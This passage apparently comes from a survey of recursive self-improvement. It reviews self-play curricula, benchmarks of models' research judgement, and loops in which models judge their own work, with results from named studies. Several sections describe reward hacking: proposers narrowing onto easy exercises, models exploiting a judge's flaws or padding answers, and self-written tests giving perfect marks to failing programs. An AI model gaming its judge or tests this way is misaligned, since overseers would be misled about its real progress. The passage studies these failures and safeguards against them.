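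That is enough to reverse rankings. Suppose agent A has a higher universal intelligence than agent B, but B earns 0.1 more than A in one environment, *ν*. A new machine could run *ν* when its input is a single 0, and run a program for the old machine when its input is ten 1s followed by that program. The new machine can still run everything the old one could, but *ν* now has a one-bit program and a weight of 1/2, while every other environment's program is ten bits longer and its weight is 1,024 times smaller. B's lead in *ν* now adds 0.05 to its score relative to A's, and A can lead by at most about 0.001 across all the other environments together, so B now has the higher universal intelligence.

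In 2015, Jan Leike and Hutter proved the stronger result that for any agent a computer can run, however foolish, some reference machine gives it a score as close to the maximum as one likes. One such machine puts nearly all the weight on an environment that rewards doing what the foolish agent would do and gives no further reward after the first deviation. They also showed that AIXI, a theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score on one machine, can come close to the lowest possible score on another.

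There is no accepted definition of a natural machine that would rule these out. Most people would reject them as contrived, because an ordinary programming language wouldn't contain a one-bit command for a strange environment. But even two ordinary languages can easily differ by ten bits on a given environment, so choosing the machine still amounts to choosing the weights.

### Agents that set their own exercises

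A loop might not need a list of all tasks if it could always find the next useful one. In nearly all systems, people decide what the agent should learn, how it should learn and how to measure its progress. Liu and van der Schaar (2025), in *Position*, argue that this stops working once the agent moves to new kinds of task or outgrows the methods its designers chose. They want agents to take over more of these decisions. Since people build every agent, Liu and van der Schaar count a decision as the agent's own if the agent makes it during learning.

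Two systems from 2025 let a language model set its own exercises. Absolute Zero, by Andrew Zhao and colleagues, uses one model in two roles. As the proposer, the model writes a short Python program and an input, and a computer runs the program to get the output. As the solver, it has to predict the output from the program and input, find an input that makes the program produce a given output, or reconstruct the program from examples of its inputs and outputs. Running the code shows whether the solver was right, so nobody has to write an answer key.

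R-Zero, by Chengsong Huang and colleagues, starts with two copies of a model, a Challenger that writes mathematical questions and a Solver that tries to answer them. There is no program to run to check the answers, so R-Zero treats the Solver's most common answer as correct.

Both systems need to stop the proposer from setting exercises that are trivial or impossible, because the solver learns nothing from either. Let *p* be the share of the solver's attempts at an exercise that succeed. The proposer's basic reward in each system is

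$$r_{\text{Absolute Zero}} = \begin{cases} 1 - p & \text{if } 0 < p < 1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases} \qquad r_{\text{R-Zero}} = 1 - 2\left|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\right|$$

| Attempts that succeed | Reward in Absolute Zero | Reward in R-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 8 | 0.875 | 0.25 |
| 4 in 8 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 7 in 8 | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| All | 0 | 0 |

Absolute Zero rewards the proposer most for exercises that the solver almost never gets right, while R-Zero rewards it most for those the solver gets right half the time. In both systems, the reward for an exercise falls as the solver masters it, so the proposer has to keep finding harder ones.

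The results were good for models of their size. Absolute Zero raised a seven-billion-parameter coding model's average score by 5.0 percentage points on programming benchmarks and by 15.2 points on mathematics, although all the exercises were about code. Among the models compared, the overall gain increased with size. R-Zero raised a four-billion-parameter model's average by 6.5 points on mathematics and 7.5 points on general reasoning. People had written all of these benchmarks. The proposer's rewards can't show that the solver is improving, because they stay about the same whether the solver improves as the exercises get harder or neither changes.

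R-Zero's method has a flaw that Absolute Zero's avoids. When a question is ambiguous or has no answer, the Solver's attempts disagree, so the question can earn the same reward as one of ideal difficulty. The most common answer also becomes less reliable as the questions get harder. Huang and colleagues found that it was correct for 79% of questions in the first round and 63% in the third.

Chen and colleagues call this kind of training the closest existing thing to an agent setting its own curriculum, but they also describe a common failure. The proposer settles on a narrow band of problems that satisfy the reward, and the solver runs out of new things to learn. For example, if the solver fails to sort nested lists half the time, the proposer can go on producing slightly different nested lists for a long time. R-Zero deducts reward for questions worded like others in the same batch, but differently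 worded questions can still exercise the same skill.

Narrowing also happens outside formal exercises. Chen and colleagues cite work in which language models talking to each other drifted towards the same few themes, whatever topic they started with. Another study they cite found that self-play collapses unless designers control both which exercises enter the training data and how the reward connects to reality. Some systems therefore train several groups of models that check each other's work. This may slow the narrowing, but none of these rewards depends on whether the chosen exercise matters.

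### Which tasks are interesting?

Difficulty is a poor guide to what is worth learning. An agent that can collect two pieces of wood in a video game can usually learn to collect three, then four, then five, making measurable progress each time without ever learning to build anything.

In 2023, Jenny Zhang, Jeff Clune and others, some of whom later built the Darwin Gödel Machine, tried to solve this with a system named OMNI. It tracks how fast the agent's success rate is changing on each task to find tasks that are neither mastered nor hopeless. It then uses a language model, given a list of tasks the agent already does well, to choose which of the others would be interesting to learn next, and the agent practises those more often. In simulated worlds that included many trivial variations and impossible tasks, agents trained this way learned more of the worthwhile tasks than agents whose tasks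 were chosen only by changes in success rate.

OMNI chose from tasks that people had listed. Its successor, OMNI-EPIC (2024), has a language model write the code for new simulated environments, including the test for success. A model then compares each new task with the most similar ones in an archive and rejects it if it isn't interestingly different.

Voyager, an agent that plays the video game Minecraft, also picks its own goals. It keeps track of what it can do and looks for goals that are new but within reach. Liu and van der Schaar report that it did better than a version that followed a curriculum written by an expert. They point out that it changes what it learns but never how it learns. Minecraft also suits this approach unusually well, because making one tool makes it possible to make the next, and language models are trained on a great deal of text about the game.

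A language model learns what counts as interesting from human writing, and human judgments of that change. According to *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025), the same person may score identical text differently when asked twice, and opinions about what makes a good research idea shift with culture, resources and the state of the science. A fixed model of interestingness would keep reflecting the tastes of the years when its training text was written. If a loop selects tasks because they are rated interesting, it will also find tasks that only sound interesting, just as it finds padded answers when the judge scores longer answers higher.

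Some theorists want a definition of an interesting task that doesn't depend on human opinion. Chen and colleagues describe one that counts a task as interesting if it is likely to lead to better compression later, meaning shorter descriptions of what the agent observes. This excludes pure noise, which can't be compressed, and familiar facts, which the agent has already compressed. The definition fits many intuitions about curiosity, but applying it would require a way to predict which tasks will improve compression. Nobody has turned it into a working guide for choosing research.

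### Can models judge a proposed direction?

Research is the hardest case, and the one that matters most for recursive self-improvement, because an agent that improves agents has to decide what to try next. Chen and colleagues split this job into two parts. One is judging whether a proposed direction is sound and deserves resources. The other is deciding which questions to consider at all, and noticing when one is no longer worth asking. *TastyBench* uses the term "strategic taste" for choosing the problem. Most benchmarks test the judging of proposals, because people can at least try to write down the right answer.

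Ho, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SoundnessBench*, tested whether language models can spot a badly designed study before anyone runs it. They started with 35,209 papers submitted to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and kept those whose reviewers were confident and agreed about the paper's soundness. After dropping papers with middling scores, they had 641 sound papers and 458 unsound ones. They extracted the hypothesis and experimental plan from each paper and removed the results. They then had twelve language models classify each plan as sound or unsound.

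With an ordinary prompt, the models on average approved 91.8% of the sound plans, but also 74.0% of the unsound ones. Ho and colleagues then told the models to reject any plan that wasn't clearly strong. Approvals of unsound plans fell to 19.9%, but approvals of sound plans also fell, to 36.2%. GPT-5.4, previously the best of the twelve, rejected everything. Claude Opus 4.6 did best, rejecting 72% of the unsound plans and approving 66% of the sound ones.

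For most models, the stricter prompt changed how willing they were to approve, not how well they could tell the plans apart. Averaging the success rates on sound and unsound plans gives about 59% with the ordinary prompt and 58% with the strict one, where tossing a coin would give 50%. Suppose a loop generates 100 research plans, half of them unsound:

| Filter | Sound plans kept | Unsound plans kept | Unsound share of what remains |
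|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50 | 50 | 50% |
| Ordinary prompt | 46 | 37 | 45% |
| Strict prompt | 18 | 10 | 35% |

The strict filter would save computing time if plans are plentiful, but it throws away nearly two-thirds of the good ones.

The labels are imperfect because the reviewers had read complete papers, and a low score might reflect sloppy experiments that weren't visible in the plan. Ho and colleagues therefore asked twelve researchers to judge 327 of the plans from the same text the models saw. The models still approved 64.8% of the plans the researchers rejected. Only one researcher judged each plan, but many of their judgments would have to be wrong to explain an error rate that high.

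SoundnessBench deliberately does not score whether a question is important. The task in *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) is to judge which of two AI safety proposals is better overall. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers graded them from 1 to 5. Four researchers graded each proposal alone, then discussed their grades in pairs and revised them. The final benchmark has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher felt strongly confident and graded the two proposals at least two points apart. Other researchers' grades agreed with that researcher's preference 77% of the time, which serves as the estimate of human performance.

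The best model tested, Claude Fable 5, agreed with the preferred choice on 60% of 92 pairs, which is only just distinguishable from chance. The others, including Claude Opus 5, did no better than chance.

Baig and colleagues found two reasons for the failures. Swapping the order of two proposals changed a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also gave too much weight to the question that had prompted a proposal, despite instructions not to. When they removed that question, accuracy rose by 17 points on the 18 pairs where both proposals answered the same one. Both problems look at least partly correctable. Fable 5 also improved from 48% to 60% when it thought for longer.

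The 77% agreement among researchers describes clear cases, not the average decision a research group has to make. Before discussion, researchers' preferences agreed with those of held-out colleagues only 53% of the time. Discussion helped only where the researcher was strongly confident, and agreement reached 77% only when the comparison was limited to those cases and to proposals with the two-point gap. A commenter on the LessWrong page for *TASTE* calculated that the researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that neither they nor the models had enough time or resources to form a considered opinion.

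A test in political science separates the research question from the method more clearly. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) had 19 models propose studies of American politics. Graders compared each proposal with a condensed version of a highly cited paper by the political economist Jim Snyder, without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the study designs of models released in 2026, whereas GPT-4's designs won only 9% of the time. But they mostly judged Snyder's questions more valuable. The human graders didn't agree consistently about the value of the questions, so Hall and Myers leave open whether models lack a skill or there is no stable standard to meet.

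Comparing models' proposals with the research scientists later publish avoids relying on graders' opinions. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gave models the research literature up to 2025 and compared over 90,000 of their proposals with papers published in the same fields in 2026. The models matched the broad directions but did much worse on the concrete approaches. This is a useful test of whether models think like researchers, but it can't identify an idea that is better than anything the researchers had.

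### Why research skill looks better in TasteVal

Jaffe and Sherburn's results seem to contradict all this. They found that Claude Opus 5.5 designs experiments more efficiently than human experts.

The benchmark has eight machine-learning problems, such as choosing training data or making a model resist hostile prompts. The model under test acts as the researcher and describes an experiment in words. A separate coding agent, the same one for everybody, runs it and reports the results, and the researcher then decides what to try next. The researcher can use up to 40 hours on one powerful chip and 120 hours in total. Human experts worked under the same conditions, with no AI help in designing or interpreting experiments, and the best human attempt at each problem became the baseline.

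The main measure is how much computing time the researcher needs. If the best expert needs 40 hours to reach a certain score and the model needs 20, the model's multiplier is 2. Opus 5.5 had an average multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its attempts cost about a thirtieth as much as human ones. For the best models, the multiplier has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025.

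The quality of the final solution has improved more slowly. It has doubled about every 14.6 months since 2023, measured against the experts' solutions, with no sign of speeding up. The newest models have therefore improved much faster at reaching a good answer quickly than at finding a better one. The multiplier also includes only the time experiments spend on the chip, and leaves out the time a model spends thinking between them. That is fair if chips are the scarce resource, as they often are in AI research.

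| | SoundnessBench | TASTE | TasteVal |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the model is given | One research plan | Two research proposals | A problem and a way to run experiments |
| What it has to do | Say whether the plan is sound | Say which proposal is better | Reach a high score with few experiments |
| What decides whether it succeeded | Reviewers' scores | A confident researcher's preference | The solution's score on hidden data |
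| Main result | Models approve 74% of unsound plans | Best model 60%, people 77% | Best model 2.3 times as efficient as the best expert |

The benchmarks measure different skills. In TasteVal, a bad idea uses up a few hours of computing, and the result shows that it was bad. A model with mediocre first guesses can do well by learning quickly from its experiments. In SoundnessBench and TASTE, the model has to answer without running any experiments, and its answer has to match a human opinion that other people may not share. SoundnessBench used older models, which may explain some of the gap. That explanation is weaker for TASTE, which included Claude Opus 5, a model that Jaffe and Sherburn also tested.

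Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, has run agents as alignment researchers under conditions much like TasteVal's. Each agent worked on one fault in a small model, and a benchmark measured whether its fix worked. The agents' best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers. An agent with a trustworthy score to aim at evidently doesn't need to be good at judging proposals in advance, because it can test them.

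Jaffe and Sherburn include choosing an interesting problem in their definition of research taste, but their benchmark supplies the problem. They also chose problems whose results are quick and easy to check. A 40-hour experiment can't show, for example, whether a new safety method will still work on much more capable models.

### Noticing that a question has stopped mattering

Even a perfect judge of proposals would not show when a loop should abandon its goal. Suppose the hospital director starts reading full reports instead of summaries because an assistant now filters the reports for her. The summarising agent can keep writing shorter, clearer and more accurate summaries, and the judge will correctly give them better grades, even though nobody reads them.

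This is the frame lock-in described earlier. Chen and colleagues point out that most other failures show up in numbers the loop already records. For instance, a program can measure how repetitive self-made exercises have become. But those numbers don't show when a goal has stopped mattering. Even A-Evolve-Training, which detected that its internal score was diverging from its external target, didn't check whether that target was still worth reaching.

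Chen and colleagues describe research agents that received records of earlier failed attempts at an open-ended problem. The records sped up the work, but they could also keep a capable agent from trying a different approach. Measurement has a similar effect on the choice of problems. A position paper that Chen and colleagues cite warns that autonomous scientists will commit the McNamara fallacy, neglecting what is important in favour of what is easy to count. The fallacy is named after the American defence secretary who tracked the Vietnam War through statistics such as enemy deaths.

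Chen and colleagues suggest several measures for a test. It could record whether an agent ever drops a line of work while its score is still rising, and whether that decision turns out to be right. It could change the circumstances so that an objective becomes pointless, then measure how much evidence the agent needs before it gives up the objective. It could check whether the agent treats the absence of an expected result as evidence. When an agent redefines its task, the test could also check which of the original requirements it keeps, since an agent that abandons an outdated goal by dropping an important constraint has not made progress.

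Models have few written examples to teach them when to stop pursuing an objective, because published papers mostly leave out failed experiments and abandoned ideas. Chen and colleagues think someone could build a benchmark of deliberately outdated objectives today, but none exists. It would also need plenty of objectives that are still worthwhile, because otherwise an agent could get a perfect score by giving up on everything.

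## Can the agent be its own judge?

An agent can judge its own work up to a point. A language model can often distinguish good answers from bad ones, and training can improve this ability. But a model tends to make the same mistakes when it judges as when it writes, so if a loop relies only on its own judgments, its scores can rise steadily while the work stays the same or gets worse. Several recent systems therefore still use some evidence from outside the loop, and much of the research is about how little of it they need.

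Having the agent judge its own work is attractive because a reward model needs fresh human judgements as the agent's writing changes, and these are slow and expensive to collect. An agent that judged its own hospital summaries could make as many comparisons as it needed. If its judgement improved along with its writing, it would still be able to judge the summaries as they got better.

### Models that train on their own scores

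In a further argument for self-judgement, *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024) suggested that an agent better than people will need better feedback than people can give. A reward model trained on people's preferences may be limited by those people's ability, and it normally stays fixed while the agent trains.

In one method, a single model writes several answers to a request and then grades them by following a written instruction. Training makes the higher-graded answers more likely and the others less likely, and the new model writes and grades the next batch. After three rounds, a version of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters had become better at grading and beat several leading models of the time, including an early GPT-4, on a benchmark that another model grades.

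However, the judge soon stopped improving. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) explains that self-rewarding training neglects the judge, so its feedback eventually becomes of little use and the model starts to exploit the judge's flaws. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) therefore gives the model a third job, grading its own judgments, so that it can train on the better ones. This brought the model's judgments closer to those of people and of GPT-4. But its answers would have kept getting longer without a correction for length, and nothing outside the model checked the third job either.

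Self-rewarding also did poorly in mathematics. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) tries to fix this by having the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole. A model probably has more trouble judging its own work in mathematics because a wrong solution can read as well as a right one.

It may seem odd that a model can learn anything from its own opinion. *Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) studies a very simple case, in which the reward for an answer *y* to a question *x* is the logarithm of the probability that the current model gives it:

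$$r_t(y \mid x) = \log \pi_t(y \mid x)$$

Here *π*ₜ is the model in round *t*. Training on this reward makes likely answers even more likely. Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each round of training squares their probabilities and rescales them to add up to one. A model that starts out right 60% of the time will be right 69% of the time after one round, 84% after two and 96% after three, while one that starts at 40% will fall to 31%, 16% and 4%. This kind of training makes a model more consistent, which helps on questions it usually gets right and hurts on the rest. A judge that reasons about an answer may do better, but only if it notices things the model missed when writing the answer.

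### Revising without new information

An agent often doesn't notice its own mistakes. In their survey, Chen and colleagues describe an influential finding that language models mostly can't correct their own reasoning without outside feedback, and that trying can make their answers worse. They also cite a study of literary translation, covering nine models and seven language pairs, in which revision mainly improved fluency, style and terminology, and did less to make the translations faithful to the original. Models do somewhat better when they can reread their work to check an explicit requirement, such as a word limit. Almost every new system in the survey bases its revisions on outside feedback, such as the result of running code.

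In *The Mirror Loop*, DeVilling (2025) measured how much models change their answers when they keep revising without such a signal. Three small models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google produced 144 sequences of ten rounds each, on tasks in arithmetic, coding, explanation and reflection. In half the sequences, the model saw only its previous answer and an instruction to improve it. Edit distance, the share of the text that changed from one round to the next, averaged 0.193 in the first two rounds and 0.087 in rounds six and seven, a fall of 55%. The fall was 84% for Claude 3 Haiku and 37% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

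A model that has found the right answer should also stop changing it, so the fall isn't a bad sign in itself. But on arithmetic and coding, where DeVilling could check the answers, accuracy stayed level or dropped slightly. The models were settling on wrong answers as well as right ones.

In the other half of the sequences, the model got one outside check in round three, such as a calculation or a fact. The amount of change rose from 0.148 in round two to 0.190 in round four, close to where it had started. New information therefore got the models revising again, though this measure doesn't show whether the new revisions were correct. The instructions also barred the models from adding new information except at the check, and this restriction must explain part of the fall. All three models are old and small by the standards of late 2026, and stronger ones may find more of their own mistakes.

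### Agents that write their own tests

A self-improving agent could write and run tests of its work as well as reread it. Tests give definite results, but the agent still decides what to test. Guo, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied this with classic Atari video games in *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents*. A language model wrote a program to play a game, along with tests for judging the program, and revised both over ten rounds. Guo and colleagues scored the programs separately in games that the model never saw, with slightly altered conditions, such as the game sometimes repeating the previous move.

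GPT-5.5's tests gave its programs perfect marks in all five games:

| Game | Random play | Human player | GPT-5.5's program | Score on its own tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 1.7 | 30.5 | 7.4 | 1.00 |
| Pong | −20.7 | 14.6 | −21.0 | 1.00 |
| Space Invaders | 148 | 1,669 | 272 | 1.00 |
| Seaquest | 68 | 42,055 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 307 | 6,952 | 879 | 1.00 |

Seven models each played the five games. All 35 resulting programs scored at least 0.70 on the tests written for them, but 15 did worse than random play. Six of those 15 were in Pong, where random play is already close to the lowest possible score. The altered conditions, which the models didn't know about, may also explain some of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain why a program with a perfect test score lost every point in Pong.

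An agent can approve its own faulty work without cheating. Suppose the bug-fixing agent wrongly believes that a program should print dates with the month first. It will write a patch that does this and a test that expects it, and the patch will pass. Adding more tests based on the same belief wouldn't reveal the mistake.

Guo and colleagues tried two rules meant to keep the agent's tests reliable. One let the agent make its tests stricter but never weaker, and the other required each program to beat a trivial one. On Breakout, both rules gave worse results than no rule for four of the six models. An agent can satisfy either rule with tests that have little to do with the real game.

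The paper's own method, SEAL, lets the agent keep its tests, but they no longer determine whether a change is accepted. Instead, the system runs the old and new programs on games hidden from the agent and rejects the new program if it scores clearly worse. The agent learns only whether its change was accepted. With SEAL, Gemini 3 Flash's average Breakout score rose from 7.9 to 30.0 and GPT-5.5's from 7.4 to 15.2, and all six models improved. Showing the agent the hidden scores never helped, and for one model the average fell from 35.1 to 12.7, though that model's results varied widely between runs.

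The hidden games may explain less of the improvement than these figures suggest. In a smaller comparison, four models each made the same number of proposals under every rule. They averaged 7.7 points with no protection, 13.9 when the system used only the agent's own tests but could reject a change and go back to the old program, and 15.4 with SEAL. Most of the gain came from being able to reject changes at all. SEAL's hidden games also didn't always predict the final evaluation. In one run, SEAL accepted a program that did better in the hidden games but lowered the final evaluation score from 17.6 to 13.8.

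Guo and colleagues also give a formula for the limits of self-judgement. Let *α* be the chance of rejecting a harmless change and *β* the chance of accepting a harmful one. Then

$$\alpha + \beta \ge 1 - \mathrm{TV}(P_+, P_-)$$

where *P*₊ and *P*₋ describe the evidence the agent sees when a change is harmless and when it is harmful. TV is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one observation. If harmful and harmless changes look almost alike to the agent, with a TV of 0.2, the two error rates must add up to at least 80%, so one of them is at least 40%. Thinking harder about the same evidence can't get round this. The formula doesn't say how large TV is in practice, and an agent with informative tests could have a high one.

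### When the checker shares the judge's bias

The obvious remedy is to have a different model check the results. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*, worked out when this is misleading. They treat the score that a loop's judge gives as the sum of the true quality *u*, a systematic bias *b* and random noise. The bias might be a liking for long or confident answers. The checker's score is similar, but contains only a fraction *λ* of that bias:

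$$\text{judge} = u + b + \text{noise}, \qquad \text{checker} = u + \lambda b + \text{noise}$$

If the checker's noise averages out and both scores use the same scale, then subtracting the starting score from the final one gives

$$\text{expected gain seen by the checker} = \text{true gain} + \lambda\,(b_{\text{final}} - b_{\text{start}})$$

A constant bias in the judge does no harm because it cancels out. But the bias will grow and cause harm if the loop keeps selecting answers that the judge overrates.

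Suppose the hospital summaries improve in true quality from 50 to 52 points out of 100. Meanwhile, the agent learns to sound more confident, which the judge likes, and the bias in its favour grows from 5 points to 25. The judge's score rises from 55 to 77. What a checker sees depends on *λ*:

| Shared fraction *λ* | Checker's first score | Checker's final score | Gain it reports |
|---|---|---|---|
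| 0 | 50 | 52 | 2 |
| 0.25 | 51.25 | 58.25 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 52.5 | 64.5 | 12 |
| 1 | 55 | 77 | 22 |

A checker that shares a quarter of the bias (*λ* = 0.25) reports more than three times the true gain. If the summaries had got worse by 4 points, any checker with *λ* above 0.2 would still have reported an improvement. The error also builds up over a long run. If a loop accepts forty changes that each add at least half a point of bias, a checker with *λ* = 0.5 will overstate the gain by at least 10 points.

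Held-out tasks don't solve this, because the checker has the same bias on new tasks. Using another company's model doesn't guarantee a low *λ* either. Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite an experiment in which a model's own judge accepted more and more of its answers while the accuracy of those answers stayed the same. Judges from other model families accepted the same wrong answers.

Measuring *λ* requires a reference whose errors are unrelated to the bias, such as a program that tests the claimed property, a fixed set of labelled answers or a panel of experts who mostly agree. If experts found a gain of 2 points in the example, the checker 12 and the judge 22, *λ* would be (12 − 2)/(22 − 2), or 0.5. For an open-ended task such as summarising, there may be no automatic reference, in which case people have to supply the judgements that the self-judging agent was meant to replace.

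### One model in every role

*Recursive Self-Improvement through Multi-Agent Self-Supervision* (Lee, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most encouraging recent result. Its loop uses one 27-billion-parameter model, Qwen3.6-27B, as the agent, the judge and the improver. The tasks are small research projects in finance, robotics and pharmacy, such as testing a trading strategy on past share prices.

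In the first stage of each cycle, the model writes a plan for dividing a task among several copies of itself, including what each copy should do and report back. It carries out the plan, compares the result with its best earlier result and revises the plan accordingly. In the second stage, it runs the best plan for each task 18 times, ranks the results and trains on the records of the top 15. Lee and colleagues remove the plan from the training data so that the model learns to organise its work this way without being told to.

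GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 graded the results, and the loop had no access to their grades. On three tasks kept out of training, they rated the new model's work above the original model's 53.9% of the time after one cycle and 69.9% after two. The model's judgement also improved. It agreed with the two graders 73% of the time at first, 91% after one cycle and 93% after two, although it had trained only on doing the tasks. Yuan and colleagues had hoped for this result. The original model did better with its successor's plans than with its own in 64% of comparisons, so the model seems to have become a better improver too.

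Three tasks are very few, and after the first cycle the new model was ahead on only one of them. GPT-5.5 had also written all the tasks that it later graded, and nobody knows how much bias the graders share with Qwen. The public benchmarks give a more mixed picture:

| Measure | Original model | After two cycles |
|---|---|---|
| MLR-Bench, average score out of 10 | 1.58 | 2.40 |
| MLR-Bench, research papers finished | 31 of 60 | 50 of 60 |
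| MLR-Bench, average score of finished papers | 3.07 | 2.88 |
| ScienceAgentBench, tasks solved | 28.8% | 31.7% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, tasks solved | 37.5% | 35.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified, tasks solved | 62.6% | 61.1% |

On MLR-Bench, a set of machine-learning research tasks, an unfinished paper scores zero. The average score rose as the model finished more papers, but the finished papers scored no better than before. The two sets of finished papers cover different tasks, so their quality didn't necessarily fall. Finishing more work is a real improvement, but even a biased judge would almost certainly notice it. Programs grade the other three benchmarks, where scores changed only slightly, some rising and others falling.

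Lee and colleagues also tried using GPT-5.5 as only the judge. This helped the search for plans less than using it as both judge and improver. They conclude that weak ideas for new plans may have limited the loop more than weak judgement did, at least for a model of this size.

### The Red Queen Gödel Machine

If the judge has to change along with the agent, the loop needs a way to tell a better judge from a more generous one. *The Red Queen Gödel Machine* (Iacob, Jovanović and colleagues, 2026) presents a search that does this. Its name refers to the biological hypothesis that species must keep adapting because their competitors do. Each version in the search's archive contains agents that do tasks, evaluators that judge the agents and an improver that edits both. The improver can also edit its own code, as in Hyperagents, and the search chooses which agents to edit in the same way as the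 Huxley-Gödel Machine.

The search runs in periods called epochs:

1. At the start of an epoch, the search freezes one evaluator. This evaluator judges all the agents' work until the epoch ends, so their scores are comparable.
2. Meanwhile, the improver produces new evaluators. The search tests these challengers on an anchor, a fixed set of cases with trusted answers. The anchor for reviewing scientific papers consists of past decisions to accept or reject papers. For grading mathematical proofs, it consists of marks that people gave.
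3. When the epoch ends, the best challenger replaces the frozen evaluator if it did better on the anchor. A tie leaves the old evaluator in place.
4. After a replacement, the search erases every score that depended on the old evaluator. It keeps the agents themselves, as well as scores from other sources such as software tests.

The comparison in the third step allows for luck by scoring each evaluator at a low percentile of a probability distribution for its true accuracy. The distribution is Beta(1 + *S*, 1 + *F*), where *S* and *F* are the numbers of anchor cases the evaluator got right and wrong. At the fifth percentile, an evaluator that got 8 out of 10 cases right scores about 53%. One that got 75 out of 100 right scores about 67%, so it ranks higher despite its lower success rate. Iacob and colleagues also prove that if every evaluator's estimated accuracy is within 3 percentage points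 of the truth, a replacement chosen by those estimates can be at most 6 points less accurate on the anchor than the evaluator it replaces.

The old scores have to be erased because two evaluators' scores aren't on the same scale. If a strict evaluator replaced a lenient one and the old scores stayed, agents scored by the lenient one would look better than equally good new agents. Rescoring every agent would take a lot of computation, so the search rescores an old agent only when necessary. The search also makes each epoch longer than the last. If the total number of evaluations doubles between one replacement and the next, all the rescoring in a run takes at most twice as many evaluations as the run itself.

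On DeepSWE, a benchmark of long programming tasks, the search added an evolving code reviewer to the usual tests. The best agent solved 82.1% of held-out tasks, compared with 75.0% for a search with a fixed evaluation. Both used GPT-6 Astra at its low reasoning setting, which solved 68.8% in a simple harness. This is strong evidence that a learned judge can help, because the final scores came from tests. But the reviewer was never the only judge, since tests also guided the search.

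Writing scientific papers is a harder case because no test can score a paper. Iacob and colleagues had four AI reviewers judge papers by the best writing agent from each search:

| Reviewer | Accepts, fixed-evaluator writer | Accepts, Red Queen writer |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted reviewer from Sakana AI | 1% | 5% |
| Reviewer from Hyperagents | 12% | 40% |
| Reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search | 64% | 86% |
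| Red Queen reviewer | 10% | 31% |
| **Average** | **21.8%** | **40.5%** |

One of the four reviewers came from the Red Queen search, but without it the average acceptance rate still rises from 25.7% to 43.7%. The winning writer took about five times as much computation to find as its rival, though another writer from the same search reached 38.8% with about as much computation as the rival. The bigger problem is that no person read the papers. The reviewers agree on which writer is better, but they accept anywhere from 5% to 86% of the same writer's papers, so the average is a poor measure of how many are good. Their agreement is also weak evidence that one writer is better if they all share a bias.

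On mathematical proofs, the Red Queen agent's lead over a system designed by people depended on which graders were included. A panel of three AI graders gave the agent an average of 4.33 points out of 7 and the human-designed system 4.07. Without the search's own grader on the panel, the scores were 4.03 and 4.08. The Red Queen agent still scored higher than the agent from the fixed-evaluator search, which got 3.60.

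Iacob and colleagues found a bias in one of their reviewers and corrected it. The reviewer from the fixed-evaluator search accepted AI-written papers at 1.4 to 1.9 times the rate of human-written ones. In the Red Queen search, the AI-written papers that a replaced reviewer had accepted became extra test cases, and later reviewers earned credit for rejecting them. The resulting reviewer accepted about 30% of each kind of paper and still agreed with 80% of the decisions in the anchor. But half the papers in the anchor had been accepted, so the reviewer was now too strict with human-written papers. The method also assumes that the AI-written papers deserved rejection, which would be a problem if some of them were good.

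The search can replace its evaluator without human help, but it can't replace the anchor, which consists of people's decisions about papers and their marks for proofs. An evaluator whose judgement became better than theirs would lose points for disagreeing with them. Chen, Zhu and Zheng point out that the anchor makes evaluators from different epochs comparable, but not the papers they judge.

### Asking people when the judge falls behind

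A fixed anchor can also stop resembling the agent's work. *Scaling Verification for Self-Improvement in Embodied Reasoning* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) reports this problem in VeriFine, a system that improves a driving model. The driving model looks at camera images, explains what it sees and chooses a path. A judge scores the explanation and the choice, and training then focuses on the kinds of scene where the model does badly.

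At first the judge worked well, and its scores on ordinary scenes correlated at 0.72 with those of human experts. As the driving model improved, its remaining failures were in harder scenes, such as a pedestrian stepping into the lane. On these, the judge's correlation with the experts was 0.07, so it was almost useless. An anchor of ordinary scenes would still have shown the judge agreeing with the experts.

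VeriFine checks whether the driving model has stopped improving on a fixed set of human-annotated scenes, and whether the judge's scores have stopped tracking the results on that set. If either happens, the system selects scenes where the judge seems uncertain or inconsistent, and experts score them. A language model revises the judge's written criteria to fit the experts' scores, then shows the experts the cases where disagreement remains. The experts can clarify the criteria or change their own scores. After one such revision, a new judge's correlation on the hard scenes was 0.74.

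Over three rounds, the driving model's reasoning score rose from 60.6 to 67.3, then 70.6 and 71.6 out of 100, with each round gaining less than the one before. A separate model graded the reasoning by comparing it with human annotations, and its scores had a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. The experts calibrated the judge on only 612 scenes, out of a collection of two million video clips. That is little human work for a system of this size, although people had also checked several thousand test scenes. The experts could still recognise good driving, and the method would be much harder to apply to work that people can't judge.

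### When the loop distrusts its own score

A-Evolve-Training, the system mentioned earlier, learned from a public contest that its internal score had become misleading. In *A-Evolve-Training*, Shi, He and colleagues (2026) had the system train a model for the contest, which involved solving logic puzzles. In each of four rounds, eight copies of an agent tried different training recipes. Another agent read their results, looked up the scores on the contest's public leaderboard and wrote instructions for the next round.

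| Round | Best internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

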